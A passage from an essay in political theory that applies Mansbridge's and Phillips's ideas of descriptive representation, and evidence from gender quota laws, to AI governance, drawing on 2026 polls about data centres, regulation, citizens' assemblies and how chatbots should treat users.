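An issue can also remain unformed because the parties have a reason to avoid it. Voters can only choose among the packages of policies that parties offer. Phillips made this one of her main arguments for descriptive representation in her 1995 book, *The Politics of Presence*. Women might agree with their parties on taxes and still find that no party had a policy on something else they cared about. In her 2023 interview, she welcomed the fact that representatives often speak from experience for people the parties overlook, even though no one elected them to do so.

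Phillips thinks it is harder for an outside expert to speak for women than for farmers, partly because policy-making on gender is still relatively new. An expert on farming can draw on a long record of what farmers have asked for and how governments have responded.

Gender quotas can be used to test whether new members change what parties do. In *The Effects of Gender Quota Laws on Work–Family Policies*, Catalano Weeks (2022) examined public spending and leave policies in countries that legally require parties to nominate a minimum share of women. She expected these laws to matter most on issues outside the class conflict around which parties historically organised. Party leaders tend to avoid such issues because they can split a party. Quotas bring women especially into right-wing parties, which previously had few, and women in rival parties can then press for the same change.

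Catalano Weeks measured how policy changed in countries that adopted a quota law, and subtracted the change over the same period in countries that did not. If paid leave grew by ten weeks in the first group and four in the second, for example, she would estimate the law's effect at six weeks. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Clayton (2023), in *Making Gender Salient*, a review of the book that includes this research, adds that Catalano Weeks covered all the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Catalano Weeks also paired Belgium and Portugal, which had adopted quotas, with Austria and Italy, which were similar but had not. According to her account for Cambridge University Press, she interviewed more than sixty politicians, officials and activists in the four countries.

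Quota laws were associated with 19 more weeks of leave that promotes equality between the sexes (paid leave that either parent can take, and leave for fathers only). Governments also reduced leave that only mothers could take. The changes were larger where the law had brought more women into office. Overall social spending, which left and right have long fought over, did not change. Catalano Weeks predicted this pattern, and it fits Mansbridge's view that descriptive representatives matter most where party positions are a poor guide.

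Catalano Weeks (2022), in *How Gender Quota Laws Change Work–Family Policies*, traced how the new members used their position. In Belgium, more women became ministers responsible for employment and social affairs, and they expanded paid leave for parents and fathers. Members of Portugal's parliament cannot be ministers, so women there worked through committees and formed the majority of a new working group on parenting and gender equality. Women often led reforms in Austria and Italy too, but there were fewer of them, especially on the right, and policy sometimes stalled or went backwards.

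Clayton raises a doubt about cause and effect. In one of the analyses, parties gave equality more space in their manifestos after a quota law, even though the number of women in parliament had not yet risen. Countries may adopt quotas when the public is already becoming more interested in equality, or the law itself may have drawn party leaders' attention to the subject, as Catalano Weeks believes. In either case, the experience of new members cannot explain that change. The larger shifts in leave policy where more women entered office are better evidence that their presence mattered.

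Parental leave is also an imperfect example of an uncrystallized interest. In surveys in these countries, women were much more likely than men to reject the idea that a preschool child suffers if the mother works, and women and men differed within parties on both the left and the right. Many women therefore already had opinions that their parties had not acted on. The research supports Phillips's argument about party packages better than it supports Mansbridge's claim that a representative's experience can reveal what people have not yet worked out.

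### Which experience, on which issue?

Xydias (2023), in *Why Theorizing and Measuring Shared Experience in Descriptive Representation*, objects that researchers seldom observe what a legislator has lived through and instead infer it from the group to which she appears to belong. If women legislators support childcare more than men do, for instance, researchers usually explain this with figures on how much domestic work women do on average. A party might make the same mistake if it chose a woman for a seat because it expected a debate on parental leave, and later learned that she had never looked after a child.

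Xydias wants researchers to find out which experience matters on each issue and who has had it. The people who have had it may not match the usual groups. For example, parents of either sex share some experience of caring with people who look after elderly relatives. She cites Helena Stensöta's finding that male Swedish legislators who had taken parental leave were more interested in social policy than those who had not. Caring for a child may have changed their priorities, or men already interested in social policy may have been more likely to take leave.

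She still treats groups as relevant, quoting Phillips's remark that the existence of women without children "does not make pregnancy a gender-neutral event". A group may know something that many of its members do not.

Peter Allen's *Experience, Knowledge, and Political Representation* (2021) treats living through something as a source of knowledge and ways of thinking. This helps explain why experience should count without assuming that a group has a common nature, and Allen thinks people should not be afraid to argue for political presence on this basis. But a selection committee would still have to find out who has had the experience.

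If the committee knows the issue, it can easily ask candidates about relevant experience. For a panel on parental leave, it can ask whether they have taken any. Xydias's advice is hardest to follow when an issue has barely taken shape, because nobody knows yet which experiences will matter. Mansbridge thinks descriptive representatives are most useful in these cases. Membership of a group is then a rough substitute for many experiences at once. Because the substitute is rough, the committee has reason to choose several members of the group with different lives, as the Illinois commission might have done by including more Black women.

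### Interests that negotiators have not noticed

In her 2023 essay, Mansbridge extended the idea of uncrystallized interests from new issues to the private needs behind familiar demands. Good negotiators, she argues, look beyond what each side says it wants to why it wants it. Suppose a union demands an end to late shifts because workers feel unsafe going home. If the employer learns the reason, it can offer taxis, which might cost less and solve the problem. Representatives may not be conscious of such underlying interests. Mansbridge thinks those who share their constituents' background are better able to find these interests by examining their own reactions, and to give the interests the weight their constituents would.

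Experience can also influence representatives without their being aware of it. In examples Mansbridge takes from Barry Burden's work, a legislator who smokes may be more opposed to cigarette taxes, and one whose relative has had cancer may favour more cancer research. Neither needs to think of himself as speaking for a group.

The example of the legislator who smokes shows a weakness in this extension. Many smokers want to quit, and some might welcome a tax that helped them. A legislator who consults only his own annoyance at the price of cigarettes would represent their habit but overlook their wish to quit. If he doesn't know where his opinion comes from, he is also unlikely to explain it to colleagues, so they can't correct him.

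Talking to others with similar experience can help representatives when interests on an issue are not yet formed. Black women in Congress formed the Black Maternal Health Caucus, where they could clarify their ideas together before presenting them to colleagues who might be indifferent or hostile. Mansbridge regards the caucus as a perfect example of how innovation on such an issue can depend on members being present and talking to one another.

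### Do representatives discover interests or create them?

All of this assumes that the interests exist before anyone puts them into words. In *Making Constituencies*, Lisa Disch (2021) argues that candidates, parties, movements and laws help to create both groups and their interests. By emphasising some conflicts over others, they change what people care about and whom they see as allies. She rejects the usual view that groups form around shared interests and then seek representatives to serve them.

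One of her examples, from the political scientist David Cameron, is the division of Belgium between Dutch-speaking Flanders and French-speaking Wallonia. The linguistic divide is centuries old, but it became a major political issue only in the 1960s and 1970s. Until 1958 the main conflict was between Catholics and secular liberals, and the government eased it that year by expanding public funding for religious schools. In the 1960s new laws fixed the borders of the two regions, made each officially monolingual and restricted bilingualism. Nationalist parties then emerged, claiming to speak for ancient peoples.

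If Disch is right, Mansbridge cannot always judge representatives by whether they acted as their constituents would have wished, because the representatives may have created those wishes. The Belgian case supports only part of this view. Politicians made language politically important, but they did not invent the two languages or the experience of speaking one of them. Similarly, Moseley-Braun may have turned Black Americans' experience of the Confederate flag into a demand about patents that few people had thought of making, but she did not create that experience.

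Disch's theory also gives another reason to care about who the representatives are. Chapman, a political theorist who draws on her work, sees nothing wrong with citizens responding to others' efforts to define the issues, and thinks groups need this to decide anything together. The danger is that a small elite may do most of the defining. This is an argument for involving a wider range of people, but a lottery could do that just as well as descriptive seats could. To justify a seat for a particular group, someone still has to show that its members would notice things others would miss.

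A representative who puts a new interest into words can at least ask the people concerned whether they recognise it. In Mansbridge's ideal of recursive representation, representatives and constituents keep in contact and respond to one another. A panel member who thinks she has found something that matters to her group could take it back to them before her colleagues act on it, and some people in the group may tell her she is wrong.

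## Is distrust over AI of a kind that descriptive representatives can repair?

A panel member who takes an idea back to her group learns something only if people there speak frankly to her. Mansbridge's argument about distrust is strongest where they would speak frankly to her but not to anyone else on the panel. Distrust over AI takes several forms. Much of the public doubts the companies that build AI and the officials who regulate it. Members of disadvantaged groups may also expect those companies and officials to misunderstand or mistreat people like them. The companies and governments competing to build the most powerful systems distrust one another. A representative's shared background can help only where a difference in background keeps people from speaking frankly.

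### The public's doubts about companies and regulators

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 59 per cent did not trust US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024 the figures were 62 per cent for the government and 59 per cent for companies.

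Distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans over two years in which a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. A change this fast probably has more to do with who holds power than with any difficulty social groups have in talking to each other.

Low confidence of this kind differs from the communicative distrust that concerns Mansbridge, because someone who expects a company to behave irresponsibly may still be willing to tell the company that.

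*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Differences in wording probably explain part of the range. Quinnipiac University got the highest figure when it asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS News and YouGov got the lowest with a question that didn't mention safety.

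Companies and officials can read these polls, but the Trump administration has still rejected calls for a slowdown. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, therefore objects to who holds power. She argues that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions without political accountability, and that nobody elected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to choose which risks everyone else should accept. Putting a nurse or a farmer on OpenAI's advisory panel would not change that unless the panel could overrule Altman.

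Still, a poll about the pace of development gives a company almost no information about how its chatbot should treat a grieving user or a frightened tenant. People may have more to say about that, and some may be reluctant to say it to the company.

### What disadvantaged groups may hold back

One might expect groups with a history of mistreatment to be the most pessimistic about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) broke down answers about confidence in government and companies by party. It published results by race, sex and income for a different question, about the effect people expect AI to have over the next 20 years.

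| US adults, February 2026 | Expect a negative effect on society (%) | Expect a negative effect on themselves (%) | Not sure of the effect on themselves (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 36 | 27 | 16 |
| Women | 43 | 33 | 22 |
| White | 43 | 33 | 18 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 26 | 24 |
| Black | 35 | 26 | 27 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Lower income | 40 | 32 | 27 |
| Middle income | 42 | 32 | 16 |
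| Upper income | 33 | 24 | 11 |

Women were more pessimistic than men, and people with lower incomes were more pessimistic than those with upper incomes, but Black adults were less pessimistic than white adults. Black Americans might still be reluctant to speak freely to AI companies. For example, a user might expect AI to do her more good than harm but not want to tell a company's researchers that its chatbot had given her condescending replies because of her dialect.

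An experiment like Broockman's in Maryland would be a better test. A company could invite users to describe a bad experience to a named staff member, vary the staff member's background at random, and compare how many users replied and how much they disclosed.

Some groups have grounds for distrust. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that the risks of AI are particularly acute for groups that are already minoritised. It lists sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

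A prisoner whom software has labelled dangerous may worry that a complaint will count as further evidence against him. He is in much the same position as the tenant who writes to her councillor about street lights, and the obstacle to his speaking openly looks like the one Mansbridge describes. He might say more to someone who has served time, and what he said could help an AI company decide whether its model should be used to profile inmates for a prison service at all.

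But the committee also warned that people often do not know that an AI system has affected them. The prisoner may know that officers moved him to a stricter wing but not that a program recommended the move. A former prisoner on a panel could hear a dozen such stories without learning what they had in common. To find out, she would need the prison service or the software company to disclose how the system works.

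The committee also learned about the profiling of prisoners from more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, whose witnesses included academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology firms and regulators. Some of what a distrustful group knows can evidently reach decision-makers through people outside the group. A descriptive representative adds most when prisoners would withhold information from campaigners as well as from decision-makers.

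### A witness for rivals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and promised independent evaluators employee-level access to its systems. Altman made the same promise within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that agreement among the companies' leaders will not stop the race. They point out that the US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage, and that American companies and officials use this fear as their main argument against binding rules.

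Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any hunter can catch a hare alone. They would all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he doubts that the others will stay.

An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much in this game. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75 per cent. At 60 per cent it will race. Reliable information that raised its estimate to 80 per cent would lead it to slow down, even though its preferences had not changed.

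Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need verification and a witness whom all of them find credible. Evaluators could do some of the verifying, but a rival government has little reason to believe their results if the companies both hire the evaluators and set the thresholds for what counts as dangerous. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that is independent of the companies and national governments and represents the diversity of humanity.

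This is a case for microcosmic selection that does not rely on shared experience with a particular group. Mansbridge's representative is useful because she is close to one side, whereas a witness between rivals must not be close to either. A former engineer from a Chinese laboratory might understand that laboratory very well, but US officials would trust her reports less because she had worked there.

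Tang has recommended an assembly in Taiwan on similar grounds. In 2024 its organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what should be done about fraudulent online advertisements that used deepfakes. They then chose 447 people who were "statistically the same as the wider polity". The members talked at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author persuaded the other nine. This rule helps show that a proposal has wide support, but it makes it harder for someone to advance a point that depends on an experience nobody else at the table has had.

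An assembly that accurately mirrored the world's population might not reassure everyone. About 17 per cent of the world's people live in China and about 4 per cent in the United States. An American president might not consider an assembly of 1,000 neutral if roughly 170 members came from China and 40 from the United States.

A witness also wouldn't help if the rivals were not playing a stag hunt. When President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. If he would rather be ahead alone than slow down together, proof that China had slowed down would only give him more reason to race.

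The assembly would also depend on experts for its facts. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, considers assemblies badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because the work is urgent and specialised and the details may be dangerous to share. Members could agree on what counts as safe and check that nobody had quietly changed the standard, but they would largely have to trust the evaluators' measurements.

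According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier proposed that a citizens' assembly with members from around the world join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. That might make OpenAI more answerable to the public, but a competitor would have no obvious reason to treat part of OpenAI's own board as an independent witness.

### Jurors without constituents

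If an AI company puts a former prisoner on its panel to hear what prisoners hold back, prisoners have to know that she is there and be able to reach her. Black people across the region brought their concerns to Mickey Leland, a Texas congressman with a well-known name and a staffed office. A juror chosen by lot usually has neither, and stops serving once the jury has reported. An adviser whom a company appoints may be unknown to the people she resembles, and those who know of her may see her as the company's choice.

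Many supporters of lotteries see the lack of constituents as an advantage. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemNext, an organisation that promotes new forms of democracy, told the podcast Denizen that assembly members focus more on the public good because they cannot stand for re-election. They also need no campaign money, which gives lobbyists less influence over them. But members who will never face voters have little reason to answer letters from the public, and the public has little reason to write to them.

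*AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the attention researchers on AI and democracy give to such temporary bodies, and argues for studying the lasting publics through which citizens act together. It compares an assembly chosen by lot to a "lossy" copy, a compressed file that has lost some of the original's detail. If the lost detail is something prisoners tell only one another, a larger sample of the general public will recover little of it.

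Mansbridge thinks introspective representation can be democratic even if representatives never hear from their constituents after the election, because the voters chose them. But prisoners did not choose the former prisoner on the company's panel. This panelist can draw on her years in prison when a new proposal comes up, and her colleagues may learn a lot from her, but she has no special knowledge of what prisoners now think.

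A longer term would give members time to find out. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, proposes a council of 100 people from across the United States who would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. Their first three months would be spent on briefings that use material from experts in government and industry. A few weeks of meetings in the members' own communities would let them learn from people those experts may never have met.

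Tang sees a similar need in assemblies chosen by lot. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang observed that even if organisers selected 10,000 people worldwide, most people would never be invited. Tang therefore wants other meetings, at every level, to gather knowledge that would help the members deliberate. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, wants community assemblies alongside a global one. In Seoul, the political scientist Euiyoung Kim ran a citizens' assembly with an online platform that passed other residents' views to the assembly's members, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of its *Supercooperation* workshop.

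These arrangements give members more information, but a distrustful person may not speak more frankly on an official website than in a letter to her councillor. To get the benefit Mansbridge describes, a panel would have to give people someone they trust to talk to. For a member who represents prisoners, for example, prisoners' organisations could choose her, or at least have the right to reject the company's choice. She would need paid time for prison visits, and permission to pass on what she heard without naming anyone. She would also need to be free to discuss draft rules outside the company, because a strict confidentiality agreement would stop her from asking prisoners about them.

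But a member with constituents is less independent. Lobbyists can reach her as easily as prisoners can, and the organisation that chose her may expect her to follow its line. That may be acceptable on a panel that needs to know what prisoners experience. It would be a serious defect in a witness who has to convince both the American and Chinese governments that she answers to nobody, so a single body could hardly do both jobs.

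## Are questions about AI values still unformed, or do they follow existing political divisions?

A former prisoner who visits prisons for an AI panel can collect the opinions that prisoners already hold. Prisoners may not have formed opinions on some questions, and the panel would then have to rely on the former prisoner's own judgment. Mansbridge expects this when interests are uncrystallized, which she identifies by three signs: the issue is new, candidates have not taken positions on it, and parties are not organised around it.

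Only some questions about AI show these signs. A voter may know exactly what she thinks of a data centre proposed near her town but have no idea whether a chatbot should tell her widowed father that it loves him.

People can also have firm opinions that do not follow party lines. If nearly everyone wants the same thing, a company can learn this from a poll, and a panel member's background adds little.

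### Data centres and jobs

In 2026 Americans quickly turned against data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each; 1,241 people answered both.

| US adults, 2026 | All, Feb–Mar (%) | All, Jun–Jul (%) | Democrats, Feb–Mar (%) | Democrats, Jun–Jul (%) | Republicans, Feb–Mar (%) | Republicans, Jun–Jul (%) |
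| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49 | 61 | 57 | 69 | 39 | 54 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65 | 68 | 77 | 80 | 53 | 58 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over ten years | 42 | 39 | 45 | 41 | 38 | 36 |

Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, slightly more among Republicans than among Democrats. Among all adults, the changes in the other two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

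In September, 65 per cent of respondents opposed a data centre in their community and 11 per cent supported one, according to the UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Even among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 42 per cent opposed one and 25 per cent supported one.

On 3 November 2026, opponents of data centre development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests about data centres. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in how the areas that restricted data centres had voted. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so these places may not be typical. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of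 voters in its exit polls also opposed data centres in their own communities.

Post-election polls give different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 per cent. Yet a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). A voter could truthfully give both answers. She might have voted mainly because of prices but still count a data centre among her top issues, especially if she blames it for her electricity bill, and she may not think of it as "AI".

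Candidates in the 2026 midterms took positions on data centres. Democrats who opposed them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican who lost in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democrat re-elected in Pennsylvania, had also become more sceptical of data centres before the election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) adds that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

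Public opinion on where to build data centres is close to settled, but the parties may only now be starting to organise around the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on it among voters in battleground contests. The figure comes from Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result. Most Republican voters also oppose local data centres, so their party has good reason to compete on the issue.

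None of this is much evidence about AI value questions, because people who object to a data centre's use of water may want quite different things from a chatbot.

Americans have clear fears about AI and jobs, but much vaguer demands. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years. The share was 66 per cent among Democrats and 50 per cent among Republicans. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard a lot of anxiety from young union members. Asked in a Newsweek discussion how policymakers should respond, he said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet." He suggested training and perhaps rules on layoffs caused by AI, but acknowledged that it would be hard to prove that automation had caused a particular layoff.

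The conflict over jobs may divide occupations before it divides parties. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup's surveys of workers, reports that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that parties' success in mobilising people will depend on whom the public believes AI helps and harms. Unions and parties have long fought over layoffs, so the issue will probably divide people along familiar economic lines once there are specific proposals to debate.

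### The pace and regulation of AI

Most Americans in both parties already want more regulation. The best guess at a stranger's answer to Annenberg's question is therefore "too little," whether she is a Democrat or a Republican.

It is less clear whether the parties' supporters are moving apart. Pew found them almost equally concerned about AI in 2025. In October of that year, a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults found that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

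The 2-point and 24-point gaps come from surveys that asked different questions, so the difference between them may not be a change over time. YouGov's figure counts only people who chose its strongest wording, so it may reflect a difference in how strongly supporters of each party hold their views, which the Wisconsin figure doesn't capture. Annenberg kept the same wording across its surveys, and the party gap narrowed slightly on all three questions in the table. But its second survey ended in July, before public warnings about catastrophic risks and Trump's attacks on "doomers" in September. The gap could have widened since then.

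Republicans and Democrats differ more clearly in their views of particular companies. In the yearly Axios Harris Poll ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap was 1 point in 2026, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, so people's views on how a chatbot should behave probably explain little of this difference. Trump's public embrace of the industry may explain more.

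Polls also disagree about which party voters trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll, published on 15 September, in which Republicans led 42 per cent to 40, within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. On 29 September, Democrats led 42 per cent to 29 in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

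Quinnipiac's respondents may have been expressing a general preference for one party, since Democrats led by 13 points on AI and by 12 points when voters said which party they wanted to control the House. On AI, 29 per cent of voters chose neither party, compared with 9 per cent on immigration and 10 per cent on the economy. The 29 per cent included 16 per cent who gave no opinion and 13 per cent who volunteered that there was no difference between the parties.

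An even larger share preferred neither party in an NBC News poll from early March, reported by The Washington Times (2026). Only 20 per cent of voters preferred the Republicans on AI and 19 per cent the Democrats, while 33 per cent thought neither party adequate and 24 per cent saw little difference between them. Some voters may have picked a side by September. But Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it, and many who name a party in such polls might not if the interviewer offered another answer.

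Politicians had offered little guidance. In September, Rothschild described Trump as wanting to build AI as fast as possible, other Republicans as more cautious, and Democrats as lacking a common plan. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, called the future of AI an "unclaimed" issue, with data centres a partial exception. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, supported candidates from both parties in the midterms, which is sensible when the industry does not yet know which party will oppose it.

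Voters want more regulation but haven't decided how to get it. Only 1 per cent of Annenberg's respondents in early 2026 were unsure whether the government had done too much or too little, but 33 per cent were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

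General feelings about AI are harder to measure. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46 per cent of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably in early October 2026, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month before. Sampling error could explain part of that change. Later the same month, Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reported an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent good. Someone who finds AI useful but fears its effect on other people could view it favourably in the first poll and call it bad for society in the second.

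Annenberg's repeated interviews help to separate unstable opinions from differences in wording. The researchers correlated each person's answers in the two surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that it did not help at all. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. It was only 0.66 for how often people used AI, so opinions about AI's effect on the country were nearly as stable as people's reports of their own behaviour.

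### Common preferences in seven countries

The best evidence that the public has already formed views on regulation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

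People preferred safety to innovation in every country, though in China the difference was not statistically significant. Across all seven countries, putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44 to 56 per cent. Preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong, and they varied more between countries. Brazilians, for instance, slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

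Lundgren and Tallberg reasonably conclude that public opinion follows identifiable principles. Respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair even if they had never thought about AI regulation, but if most had been guessing, the researchers would not have found the same preference for safety in all three areas of use.

But those principles do not match party divisions. Left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people preferred, while people who thought AI riskier put more weight on safety. A voter's usual party is therefore a poor guide to her views on these matters, as Mansbridge would expect when parties have not organised around an issue. Lundgren and Tallberg also expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects.

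Politics seems to matter more in Britain. NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that political values strongly influence British attitudes to AI, particularly when the government uses it for surveillance or welfare decisions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about general rules, while surveillance and welfare decisions are specific uses of state power that British parties have argued about for decades.

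*The UK AI Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults, also describes a public that has already formed strong views, with 85 per cent wanting stronger laws to make AI safe. The researchers sorted people into six "mindsets", which predicted their policy views more reliably than demographic traits did. Only one of six policy trade-offs in the survey really divided the country, with the sides seven points apart: whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve services. Voters who had stayed with the Labour Party tended to support sharing, and those who had left tended to oppose it more intensely.

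In the United States, then, the issue of regulation is still settling. The public has chosen a direction, but neither the public nor the parties have decided on the means. Candidates for the 2028 presidential nominations will probably have to explain what they would do, and if they disagree along party lines, voters may soon follow them.

### The political slant of models

In February 2024, Google's image generator drew some of America's Founding Fathers as people of other races, and critics took this as proof of left-wing bias. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which gave altered pictures of historical figures as one of its examples.

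The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" rules out deliberately building partisan judgments into a model, and the order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order doesn't cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public, but a company that wants government contracts may find it easier to apply the same standard to all its models.

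By Mansbridge's three signs, this issue has crystallized. A president has taken a public position, and American parties have long been organised around disputes over race and gender. A conservative who had never used a chatbot could form a view of the Founding Fathers pictures from her opinion of diversity programmes. On an AI panel, her party might therefore be a better guide to her general attitude than her occupation or home town.

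Her party would be less help in deciding what neutrality requires. Suppose a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate. American politicians disagree about this far more than climate scientists do, so a model that gave both sides equal weight would be neutral between politicians but inaccurate. The order requires truth as well as neutrality, and someone has to decide which matters more in each answer. A model trained to be neutral between Democrats and Republicans might still favour one side when a Belgian user asks whether Flanders should be independent.

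The parties could also switch positions. John Gerzema, who heads the Harris Poll, told Axios that its surveys had placed large technology companies more on the left for a decade, but that AI firms other than Anthropic had since shifted to the right. If Democrats come to see chatbots as the products of Trump's allies, they may start complaining about slant too. The general issue follows an existing political division for now, but the detailed rules remain unsettled.

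### How models should treat users

Developers also have to decide when a chatbot should refuse a request, how blunt it should be about a user's bad business plan, whether it should encourage a lonely person's affection, and what it should say about its own nature. One dispute over refusals reached national politics, when Anthropic kept its safeguards against surveillance and autonomous weapons. But that dispute concerned what a government may do with a model, and its outcome would not determine how a chatbot should answer a teenager who asks about dieting.

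Surveys seldom include questions about such choices. The Wisconsin survey comes closest, with questions about the morality of AI and about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music). When asked whether creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, 36.8 per cent of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, about twice the share who gave that answer on whether AI will have harmful unintended consequences. Some may have chosen the neutral answer after careful thought, and others may have found the question odd. Still, the difference suggests that people have thought more about what AI might do to society than about AI as a moral issue.

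Respondents' answers on the status of AI fit together poorly. About 65 per cent agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, but 56 per cent disagreed that these systems can distinguish right from wrong. These figures total 121 per cent, so at least 21 per cent of respondents must have given both answers. Some may have meant that AI companies should be responsible. Others may hold a machine responsible as they would a faulty lift, without thinking it has a conscience. Someone drafting rules for a chatbot could not tell from these answers whether it should apologise for its mistakes as though it were to blame.

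Politicians have begun to address one part of this subject, the protection of children. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human. Rules on children's emotional attachment to chatbots are therefore settling, and there is little sign that the parties are divided over them.

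Adults are a harder case. The widower in Texas talks to a companion chatbot every evening. His daughter might be relieved that he has company, or alarmed that he has stopped calling his friends. Neither political party has given her a position to adopt, and a poll showing that most people worry about AI would not help a developer decide whether the chatbot should encourage him to go out. Someone who has lived alone after a death might notice that a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person is welcome in the afternoon but cruel at two in the morning. The question of how models should treat adult users is an AI value question in the strict sense, and it is largely unformed on all three of Mansbridge's signs.

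### New questions and old values

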